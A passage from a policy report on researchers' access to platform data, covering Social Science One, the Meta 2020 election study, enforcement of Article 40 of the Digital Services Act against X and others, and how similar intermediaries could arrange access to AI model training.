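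Most of the other rules dealt with a particular conflict of interest.

| What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|
| Facebook favours friendly researchers | Outside academics review proposals and the commission decides |
| Facebook blocks an embarrassing paper | Researchers publish without its approval |
| Facebook's money influences the work | Eight foundations pay for the research and for the core group's time |
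| A foundation promotes its own politics | The foundations pool their money, and none of them funds a study alone |
| Core members use company secrets to advance their own research | They cannot apply for the grants |
| Facebook quietly breaks its promises | The commission must tell the public, without asking Facebook first |

The researcher's university also had to sign the data agreement. Social Science One negotiated a standard version in advance so that each university's lawyers would not have to start from scratch.

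Facebook kept more control than the table suggests. Facebook and the foundations jointly chose the commission's two co-chairs, and Facebook had a say over the general topic. It could also stop a project for breaking the law, violating privacy, interfering with a lawsuit or harming its "competitive standing". The last reason could cover a lot of research that a company dislikes.

Facebook described the topic's focus as "entirely prospective", meaning researchers would study upcoming elections. Yet much of the public concern was about foreign influence on the 2016 US election. The dataset Facebook eventually released began in January 2017, two months after that vote.

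King and Persily defend the company's right to set the topic, arguing that no company would take part without it and that foundations also limit what their grants can cover. Foundations do set such limits, but they are rarely the subject of the research they fund.

### Why the data took twenty months

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress about the plan in April 2018, and researchers could apply from July. King and Persily expected the data to take about two months to prepare.

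The first round of applications closed that November. Peer reviewers selected the proposals without input from Facebook, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019). The winning teams, announced in spring 2019, planned to study how fake and polarised news spreads, how people used Facebook around Italy's 2018 election, and disinformation campaigns in a German election. In August, BuzzFeed News found that many of the teams were still waiting for the data they needed.

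The foundations then complained that 83 scholars had received only part of the promised data, which made some of the approved projects impossible (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). They recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the rest by 30 September. The council, which administered the grants, stopped reviewing new proposals but promised to pay existing researchers in full.

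The foundations' threat to leave was weak because their money went to the researchers. Facebook risked embarrassment if the foundations left, but it would not lose any funding.

In September, Facebook released only the limited version of the dataset, and the foundations did not renew their support. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the eight, said the original project would end "as planned" that year, and Social Science One and Facebook described the funding as a planned one-year term. But in August the foundations had said they might extend their support if the data arrived, so the project probably lost funding because of the delay.

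King and Persily then used their right to criticise Facebook in public. In December 2019 they signed a statement with Social Science One's European advisers, who complained of "eternal delays" and doubted that the model could make much more progress. The signatories asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to put in writing any legal barriers that the companies believed prevented them from sharing data. They also noted that Facebook already had a process for approving businesses to use its data interfaces, and asked for the same access for scientists.

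Facebook released the fuller dataset in February 2020. The criticism may have helped, but dozens of employees had worked on the dataset, and the work was probably well advanced by December.

King and Persily say most of the twenty months were spent negotiating with Facebook about privacy, getting different parts of the company to agree, and waiting for it to build systems secure enough for sharing data. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its settlement with a US regulator stopped researchers from analysing records of individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed but acknowledged that Facebook would have to pay the fine if they were wrong, and the two sides compromised on differential privacy.

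After this experience, the founders of a voluntary scheme asked governments to legislate. They wanted regulators to protect companies that share data for research, and even to require sharing.

Facebook kept some important promises. According to King and Persily, it let Social Science One approve the researchers and did not demand to approve their findings. The dataset later grew to about 57 million links, according to Social Science One's *Partnerships*. But the commission's inside access did not prevent the error, discovered in 2021, that left about half of US users out of the data.

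### The 2020 election study

Social Science One also helped start a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election, in which outside academics worked directly with the company's own researchers. Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas led the academics, who numbered 17 according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

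The team ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Some stopped using their accounts for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Facebook's algorithm chose. The team surveyed them to see whether their political attitudes or knowledge changed.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer of the project. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read the team's emails and drafts. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about what he saw.

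The academics controlled the design of the studies and the wording of the papers. They often disagreed with Meta's researchers about methods, and had the final say. Meta paid for the studies, and its staff handled the users' raw data. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they could not work on the data themselves.

The academics could probably have had the raw data if they had become temporary employees of Meta, as academics who work with social media companies often do. But they decided to take no money from Meta, which Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) was "crucial to our independence". They faced the same standoff that King and Persily had described, and gave up some access to stay independent.

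Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. Some academics also wanted to design and test changes to Facebook that might reduce polarisation, but Meta allowed only experiments with options that already existed. The study could therefore compare the current feed with an older kind, but couldn't test whether a new kind would be better than both.

### Independence by permission

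In a 2023 article in *Science*, Michael Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

For example, the academics on one paper asked Meta for network data, which records who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that the data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used some, because another team on the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta's staff had held something back. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

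Meta's staff also influenced the order of the papers. They recommended finishing the experiments first and told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was a good practical reason to start with them. But this order meant that the first headlines suggested Facebook had done little harm, while more than a dozen papers were still to come.

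Meta also wanted to publish its own interpretation before the first four papers came out, but it waited after Tucker and Stroud objected. When the statement appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did. Meta could still exaggerate what the papers showed, even though the academics could stop it from changing them.

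Meta disputed the claim that the academics lacked independence. Its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says they had full operational and intellectual independence and did not answer to the company. Several of the researchers, and Wagner himself, told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research.

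This reply is compatible with Wagner's criticism, because a company can provide nearly everything outsiders request if they don't know what else it has. The participants mostly seem to have accepted the point. According to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), they thought the project had shown the value of access but warned against basing future collaborations on the same arrangement. In a separate dispute, critics later questioned whether the feed Meta used for comparison was typical.

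King and Persily's commission might have helped with the network data, because its core members were supposed to know what the company held. The election study had no such group. Wagner could observe the meetings and describe the problem afterwards, but it was not his job to find data for the team.

The academics' decision to work unpaid would also be hard to copy. They relied on their universities to pay for research assistants and a public relations firm, which many institutions could not afford. All of them already had connections to Social Science One, which saved time, but Wagner notes that people could argue Meta had effectively vetted them in advance.

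### Regulators as intermediaries

Digital Services Coordinators can order a platform to share data, a power that Social Science One lacked. They can also require platforms to explain their algorithms and hand over data for the coordinators' own supervision. This could give them some of the inside knowledge that King and Persily wanted for their commission, but they need enough skilled staff to use it. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* that governments must fund coordinators properly and protect their independence. They see the Irish coordinator as a possible bottleneck.

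The Digital Services Act also allowed the European Commission to set up "independent advisory mechanisms" where necessary. Outside experts and mediators can't make a coordinator's decision for it, though. This keeps responsibility clear, but it also means a good mediator can't speed up a coordinator that is short of staff.

The UK is still deciding what kind of intermediary to create. Ofcom, its communications regulator, set out three versions in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025).

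| Version | What the intermediary does | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Vets researchers and gives them a way in to data that companies make available | The company |
| Notice to service | Vets researchers and passes on their requests for specific data | The company |
| Repository | Runs a portal to the companies' data, or stores the data itself | The company or the intermediary |

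The full report, Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, compares the second version to Article 40(4). Under the first version, the intermediary could not make a company provide a particular dataset, so a company might offer only harmless data. Any version would need researchers, data scientists and lawyers, and Ofcom was unsure whether an existing authority could do the job.

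Companies see some benefit in an intermediary too. They overwhelmingly told Ofcom that an independent third party, or whichever body runs the access scheme, should judge whether a request is proportionate, rather than researchers. An intermediary could also protect companies from requests that would take too much work. One company told Ofcom that building a system to record new data could take six months to a year.

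A taskforce of researchers and policy experts then examined the options. Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, the taskforce's interim report, called for a secure repository, independent intermediaries and a legal right for accredited researchers to request data. The final report followed in September 2026. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, lists its three main routes:

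- Clearer legal guidance for researchers who collect public posts automatically, known as scraping.
- Better ways for people to donate their own data. Born in Bradford, a large health study, currently has to ask children how long they spend online, which reveals nothing about what they see there.
- An independent intermediary, set up by law, to accredit researchers and arrange secure access to data that the other two routes cannot reach.

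The taskforce considers the intermediary the most significant proposal, but it will also take the longest. Boutopoulou, who led the writing of the final report, says in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. Parliament passed a law in 2025 that lets the government create an access scheme, but as of September 2026 the government had not opened its consultation.

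British law already lets Ofcom demand information for its own investigations. A court rejected a challenge by Meta, X and TikTok to some of these demands, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Researchers cannot use this power, which Orben and colleagues say was not meant for regular research access.

### Five choices that decide how much an intermediary can do

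The existing arrangements differ in who appoints the people in charge, who pays, who holds the data, who can compel the company and who can speak publicly.

| | Social Science One | 2020 election study | Digital Services Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Facebook and the foundations chose the co-chairs, who chose the other members | The team came from scholars connected to Social Science One | Each EU country designates its own |
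| Who pays | Foundations | Meta paid for the study, but not the academics | National governments are responsible for adequate funding |
| Who holds the data | Facebook | Meta | The platform, the researchers or a secure facility |
| Who can compel | No one | No one | The coordinator |
| Who can speak publicly | The commission about Facebook's conduct, and researchers about their results | The academics about their results, and Wagner about the process | Researchers must publish their results, and the coordinator publishes an overview of each request |

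The power to compel a company to provide access seems to matter most. Social Science One had distinguished members, independent funding and the right to complain, but it still had to wait for Facebook to provide data. The slow start of Article 40(4) shows that this power is useful only if the intermediary can process applications.

Who appoints the members may matter less than it seems. King and Persily owed their positions partly to Facebook, yet they publicly criticised it. Their reputations and university jobs did not depend on the company, and the agreement protected their right to speak. An intermediary's staff might criticise the company much less if they hoped to work there later.

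Independent funding protects researchers from pressure, but it does not put pressure on the company. The foundations could have stopped paying for the project, but that would have hurt the academics more than Facebook.

### Who could do this for AI models?

The British proposals of 2025 and 2026 are about social media, but the same designs could work for training access. A government institute, a nonprofit auditor or a university computing facility could each do part of the intermediary's work.

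**A government institute.** The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models. Either could act as what Ofcom calls a "notice to service" intermediary. It would vet the team behind the tea experiment, check the proposal and ask the developer to run the training. The state would pay, so the developer could not threaten the institute's budget.

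But these institutes negotiate their access with developers. If an institute publicly criticised a company for refusing researchers, it might lose access for its own safety tests. Either the institute would need a legal power to demand training runs, or a separate body should handle researchers' requests. A government might also want to keep some findings secret for national security reasons, so researchers would need a guaranteed right to publish harmless results.

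**A nonprofit auditor** such as METR knows how to test models and would probably spot a weak excuse for refusing a request. But it also wants access for its own research, so it would be choosing between its own projects and those of other applicants. King and Persily's rule for the core group would solve this. A few staff members could spend two years inside the developer under a confidentiality agreement. During that time, they could not apply for training runs or publish research based on what they saw. Their colleagues could continue the auditor's ordinary work.

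A nonprofit could also run the center that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 to pass reports of flaws to every affected developer. The center would need neither access to model weights nor the power to compel companies, so it could start sooner.

**A university computing facility** would be the equivalent of Ofcom's repository. The university could run the online workspace and check what researchers take out, while the developer keeps the weights and does the training. Alternatively, the university could store the weights, but a developer is unlikely to accept that for its newest model because a theft could do it serious harm.

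OpenAI might agree to let an independent body hold a retired model. If a university held GPT-4.1 after its retirement, researchers could run later tests without relying on OpenAI to keep the model available. The university would need strong security and expensive hardware, and OpenAI might refuse if the old weights revealed methods it still uses.

### What an agreement on training access should include

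The best arrangement would probably combine these bodies. A public authority would have the power to compel access, an independent panel would choose the projects, and the university would run the workspace. The developer would train the models on its own machines. Until a law creates that power, the rest could start by agreement, with a few rules to avoid repeating Facebook's problems.

The developer should complete one practice project before the panel invites applications. The tea experiment would be a good choice because it is harmless and involves every step, from uploading the conversations to releasing the paper. Social Science One made the mistake of inviting proposals for a dataset that Facebook had not yet built, and 83 scholars lost time as a result.

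Two or three people on the panel should be able to see which training methods and model versions the developer has. They would not publish research based on this, but they could tell a team about methods or versions that would be useful to it, as someone should have done with Meta's network data. The agreement should also protect the developer's employees when they volunteer such information. Wagner recommends this kind of legal protection for researchers inside social media companies.

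If the developer refuses a project, it should give the panel a written reason that names the law or the specific risk. "Competitive standing" should not be enough. The panel should publish the number of refusals and missed deadlines every three months, without asking the developer's permission.

Developers should pay for the computing, because few foundations could afford to train frontier models at commercial prices. King and Persily suggested that a company could put money into an independent trust, which would pay the researchers. AI developers could similarly commit a fixed number of training runs for three years and let the panel allocate them. A developer that disliked one team's findings could not then cut off the next team by reducing the budget.

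## How do companies resist, and what happens when regulators compel them?

Companies that resist sharing data with researchers usually approve few applications, take months to answer, charge high prices or hand over less than a study needs. They rarely refuse openly. The European Commission fined X for several of these practices in December 2025. X has until January 2027 to change them, and its owners are asking a court to cancel the fine.

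### How X kept researchers out

When X was still called Twitter, it gave academics free access to its data. Under Elon Musk, the company ended that programme and steered rejected applicants towards paid access. Much of what the public knows about X's methods comes from the Commission's decision, which Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released in January 2026, presenting it as proof of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which has itself failed to get data from X.

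The decision concerns public posts, which researchers request directly from the platform under Article 40(12). For five months after this rule took effect in 2023, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it approved 4.7 percent of applications. It told the Commission that three employees assessed applications, all part-time. Applicants sometimes waited more than a month for a reply, while X gave them two weeks to answer its questions. X would ask for more detail on one part of an application and then reject the application because of another part.

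X also read the eligibility rules narrowly. Suppose a political scientist in Chicago wanted to collect posts about elections in ten countries, four of them in the EU, to study how foreign governments try to influence voters. X would have rejected the application because the researcher was outside the EU. It would also have objected that the project was about people misusing X rather than how X works, and that it wasn't exclusively about Europe.

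The Commission rejected all these arguments. The research has to help people understand risks in the EU, but the researcher can live anywhere and study other countries for comparison. X also could not turn researchers away just because they were not affiliated with an institution.

X offered researchers data equivalent to its "Pro" service, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more. The Commission concluded that charging researchers for public data unlawfully restricts their work.

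X's terms also banned scraping, and the Commission found that this ban directly contradicted Article 40(12). Researchers who meet the conditions can scrape without asking first, but X might still block them until they show that they qualify. However, the Commission found no breach in how long X let approved researchers keep their access.

### High approval rates can hide poor access

A platform's approval rate doesn't show whether approved researchers get enough data to study. The Weizenbaum Institute's tracker found that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Yet the Commission has made a preliminary finding against TikTok too, partly because of the data that researchers receive after approval.

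Companies can resist sharing data by defining "publicly accessible" narrowly. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, ran test accounts on Instagram during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and then looked for the same posts in Meta's research tool. Meta includes only accounts with a minimum number of followers, and that rule alone excluded 49 percent of the posts that Instagram had shown the test accounts. Meta has changed its definition of public content three times since it launched the tool.

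Application forms can also narrow research before anyone reviews it. According to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk on the tracker, some platforms ask for information that Article 40 does not require. The forms also influence what researchers say they will study. A team that expects a platform to reject a broad question may propose a narrower one, and the approval rate would not show the change.

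### Bans and lawsuits

Some researchers collect data themselves instead of applying for access, which exposes them to legal threats. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. This let the researchers study how advertisers targeted people in more detail than Facebook's public archive allowed.

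Facebook told them to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts, which also cut off their access to the advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

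Facebook had some reason to worry. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app had collected the data with permission from only some of the people affected, and a browser extension could read everything on the user's screen, including friends' posts. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed this extension's code and found that it collected adverts and information about them, but not friends' posts. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

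Facebook also threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021, according to Marsh and Seiling. They consider X the most aggressive company in suing researchers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used scraped posts in a report on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for criticising it, and X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit can cost a small organisation a lot of money, and the risk of being sued may deter other researchers.

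### The fine against X

The X decision was the first in which the Commission found a breach of the Digital Services Act. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* divides the €120 million fine as follows:

- €45 million for blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts X had verified.
- €40 million for failing to give researchers access to data.
- €35 million for an inadequate archive of adverts.

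At September 2026 exchange rates, €40 million would buy the $5,000-a-month service for about 760 research teams for a year. X would probably not have lost that many sales by giving researchers free access, so refusing them probably cost it more than complying would have.

X had 90 working days to fix the problems with researcher access and advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In its action plan, X promised to screen applications faster, provide data free of charge and remove the ban on scraping by eligible researchers from its terms. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*. X then had six months to make the changes, after which it must submit an independent audit.

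The board of national Digital Services Coordinators had advised that the plan, particularly its audit, was insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points. The board's concern seems justified. Bekavac and Palmieri say that X received the only critical report in the first round of DSA risk audits and then switched auditors. They also point out that X could drop the scraping ban from its terms and keep blocking scrapers by technical means.

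The Commission opened the case in December 2023, so researchers will have waited about 37 months when the changes are due, and a doctoral student who needed the data when it opened might have graduated by then.

### The appeal

On 16 February 2026, X and its owners filed three court cases against the decision, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the case filed by X.AI Holdings, the parent company. The company makes eight arguments, and only the seventh is about researchers. In it, the company argues that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and added duties that the article does not contain.

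Several other arguments concern whether the parent company should be liable and whether the Commission gave it a fair hearing. The court could therefore reduce or cancel the fine without deciding what researchers are entitled to. If the court accepted the seventh argument, other platforms could go back to charging researchers or banning scraping.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the department accused the Commission of overreaching to control American companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make such laws and that it has plenty of evidence. A regulator that fines an American company now has to expect opposition from the American government as well as from the company.

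Researchers have come under pressure too. The House Judiciary Committee published the names of people in Europe who study disinformation, and the US government has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA.

### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok may have made researchers go through burdensome procedures to request public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* adds that researchers ended up with partial or unreliable data. Companies can reply to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. Meta denied any breach, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

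A company can also avoid a fine by promising changes that the Commission then makes binding. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes this as effectively a settlement. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, did this in June 2025. Its promises covered, among other things, researchers' access to public data and how it detects illegal products.

| Company | Action on researcher access | Position in early December 2026 |
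|---|---|---|
| X | Finding of a breach and a fine, December 2025 | Changes due by mid-January 2027, then an audit; appeal pending |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, October 2025 | Apparently no final decision |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding, October 2025 | Apparently no final decision |
| AliExpress | Binding commitments, June 2025 | Commitments in force |

Meta and TikTok have settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments about its advertising archive in December 2025. Almost a year later, the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report posts and challenge moderation decisions, but its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers. On 3 December 2026 the Commission made another preliminary finding against Meta, this time about scam adverts. Researcher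 access may be moving more slowly because it competes with problems that directly affect far more people.

### Suing without waiting for the regulator

Researchers in Germany have obtained data much faster by going to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit, wanted X's public data to look for bot networks and foreign interference around Hungary's election in April 2026. X refused. On 17 February the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to provide access without quotas until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for DRI and the nonprofit that helped it sue, explain the case in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

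X argued that only individuals could count as researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political objectives. The court rejected both arguments. It also dismissed X's complaint about DRI's data protection, partly because X had not explained what was wrong with it.

DRI had lost an earlier case over the German election because it waited too long to sue. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two. The second time, DRI gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

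The judges also had to decide whether a German court could hear the case, because X has its European base in Ireland. They treated the refusal as a civil wrong, which let DRI sue in Germany rather than in Ireland, where litigation is expensive and a researcher who loses can face a large bill. *Data access under the DSA*, by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, describes the judgment as final. Other German courts do not have to follow it, and the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in this way.

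### What a platform can object to under Article 40(4)

The law limits a platform's objections more tightly for non-public data. A platform can ask to amend a coordinator's reasoned request only if it does not have the data or if providing access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

Suppose the Irish regulator had approved Goanta and Iamnitchi's project and asked TikTok for posts that users had reported and its internal guidelines for moderators. TikTok could say it no longer had any posts it had already deleted, and it could argue that publishing the guidelines would teach people how to avoid moderation.

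But TikTok would have to suggest an alternative that still served the research, such as providing monthly counts of the deleted posts and letting the team read the guidelines in a secure environment. A vague objection is harder to sustain when the platform has to explain what it can provide. The regulator then decides whether to change the request.

If TikTok disagreed with the regulator's decision, it could ask for mediation. An impartial mediator would try to get the two to agree, for instance to remove a few passages on how TikTok detects fake accounts. If the talks failed, TikTok would have to comply or go to court.

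Platforms have apparently not used this procedure yet, because coordinators had not approved any applications as of September 2026. The trade secret ground will probably cause the most disputes, because recommendation algorithms are commercially valuable and many researchers want to study them. If regulators let companies withhold everything commercially valuable, researchers would learn little about the systems that create the risks.

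### Is privacy a good reason to refuse?

Privacy is a better argument for limiting researchers' access than many critics of platforms admit. People who post under their own names may reveal their religion, health or political views, and they have not agreed to appear in a researcher's database. They may also delete a post after a researcher has copied it. In 2022 the Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million after outsiders scraped details of about 533 million Facebook users. Such a fine gives a company reason to be careful about opening its data to more people.

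TikTok responded to the October 2025 findings by saying that demands to loosen its safeguards put the DSA in tension with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It asked regulators to explain how companies should reconcile the two.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of Europe's national privacy regulators, has only partly answered. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, have chapters on topics including advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of minors, but none on Article 40. TikTok therefore still has no detailed guidance on what to remove from a dataset before sharing it.

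The guidelines do help in two ways. They accept that the DSA duty to protect children can be a legal basis for using personal data if the use is necessary and proportionate, and the same reasoning could apply to the duty to share data with researchers. They also tell DSA regulators and privacy regulators to consult each other when a case falls under both laws. A platform that believes a request would break privacy law could therefore expect the coordinator to ask the privacy regulator, which is better than letting the platform decide whether its own objection is valid.

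X cited data protection to exclude researchers outside the EU, but this argument was weak because anyone who paid could get equivalent data. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that data on sale for $5,000 a month cannot be too sensitive for vetted researchers. The Commission answered that X must ensure any transfer abroad complies with the GDPR.

The privacy argument is stronger for data that platforms do not sell, such as private messages or records of what each person watched. Even for such data, a platform can often reduce the risk by removing names, shortening the period covered or using a secure environment. Privacy justifies refusing access only if these measures would fail to protect people or would make the research impossible.

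### Companies resist regulators too

Regulators also have trouble getting data. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X on how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. Ofcom wanted the figures for its own supervision, not for researchers. The three companies challenged the demands in court that October.

*Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called its notice from Ofcom the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator. Meta said Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven Meta services without a clear purpose, and TikTok accused Ofcom of bypassing a separate monitoring system with its own safeguards. Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new law was working and had already narrowed its request.

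Law360 later reported that the companies had lost. Their complaints about burden and unclear purpose would apply equally to a researcher's request. If companies will go to court against a regulator that can fine them up to 10 percent of global turnover, a university with no such power should expect at least as much resistance.

### Which objections AI developers could raise

An AI developer that did not want to train a model on the tea conversations could raise many of the same objections, and some would be fair in particular cases.

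| Objection | When it would be fair | What the developer should offer |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do that kind of training | The method would need months of new engineering | The closest method it already uses |
| The project would reveal trade secrets | The team asks how the developer trained the original model | To run the step itself and return only the results |
| The project would endanger security | The team wants to remove refusals from the newest model | An older model or a more secure workspace |
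| The project would violate privacy | The training examples contain real people's messages | To train on anonymised or invented examples |

None of these would justify refusing the tea experiment on a model that customers can already fine-tune, since its conversations are invented and harmless.

X claimed that its data was too sensitive for researchers, but what it sold to customers undermined that claim. Google similarly sells fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it could hardly argue that a vetted academic would endanger the model by using the same service. Researchers will no longer be able to make this argument about OpenAI's service once the company stops new training jobs in January 2027. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that a developer refuses to everyone, such as training that removes a model's safeguards.

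Price could be a harder problem for training access than for access to X's posts. X already had the posts, and giving one more researcher access cost it little. A large training run is expensive, so a developer could fairly charge for it or limit the number of runs. The developer should publish the price and the limit in advance so that a reviewer can check whether it charges its critics more.

### When employees help outsiders

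Outside evaluators often depend on employees who know what to ask for. A recent dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what those employees are allowed to tell outsiders. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information.

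The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The public accounts do not settle who is right. A company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets, but employees need to know what they can tell an evaluator without losing their jobs. An agreement on training access should name the employees who work with the outside team, list the subjects they can discuss and specify who decides in doubtful cases. If the company later accused one of those employees of breaking the rules, both sides could refer to the agreement.

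### What researchers could do about a refusal

Researchers currently have few legal remedies if a developer refuses to train a model for them. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access for its own evaluations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse, by up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Researchers cannot use this power, just as they cannot use Ofcom's. The DSA's remedies apply only to designated services. ChatGPT became one in August 2026, but its designation does not by itself give anyone a right to fine-tune the model behind it.

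Until a law creates such a right, researchers would have to rely on a contract. It should require the developer to answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and to suggest an alternative whenever it refuses. If the developer missed the deadline, the researchers could go straight to an independent arbitrator in their own country. DRI's experience suggests that the arbitrator should be able to order access quickly, while the research is still useful.

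The contract should also stop the developer from winning a dispute by delaying it. If the tea team's dispute over GPT-4.1 were unresolved when the model was due to be retired in January 2027, OpenAI would have to keep the model available until the arbitrator decided and, if the team won, until the team finished its experiment.

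## How can researchers tell whether what they were given is complete and faithful?

Researchers usually can't tell from the data alone. They need something to compare it with, such as a second source or a total they already know. Facebook once gave researchers a dataset that left out about half of its US users, and the error went uncorrected for about nineteen months. Checking a closed AI model is harder because outsiders rarely have another copy of it.

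### Facebook's missing users

When Facebook released the fuller version of its URLs dataset in February 2020, it told researchers that the data covered all its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* revealed in September 2021 that the data included only users who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. The dataset therefore described a more political group than Facebook's US users as a whole.

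Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem in August 2021. Facebook had just published a public report on the most widely viewed content in the US. According to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*, Giglietto compared this report with the dataset and found that the results didn't match. Facebook apologised, blamed a technical error, and said that data from other countries did not appear to be affected.

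By then at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and dozens of papers had relied on it, according to Gary King, the co-chair of Social Science One. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which reposts a Washington Post story, also quotes the former co-chair, Nathaniel Persily, who called the error "a fundamental breach of promises". *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that some researchers told reporters they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk.

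The margins of error in these papers did not reveal the problem, because they accounted only for the noise Facebook had added to protect privacy, not for people missing from the data. On the day Facebook admitted the error, Bailey and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that it covered only half of US users.

One team had already seen a sign of the error without recognising it. In July 2021, Allen and colleagues put the share of fake news clicks in Facebook's dataset at 10 percent. They got only 7 percent from Nielsen's browsing records after removing rarely shared links to imitate the way Facebook had selected its data. The gap could also have arisen because the two datasets might cover phones and computers differently.

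Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis on the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*, and Facebook's team did the same and got matching results. The fake news share fell to 7 percent, the same figure they had got from the Nielsen records. Their main finding held because the dataset still exaggerated the share of fake news, though by a factor of about three instead of four.

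The missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the rest, so the error made Facebook look worse than it was. Facebook is therefore unlikely to have left them out on purpose. The error also shows that researchers need to check data even when the provider has nothing to gain from a mistake.

### When the company changes what researchers are measuring

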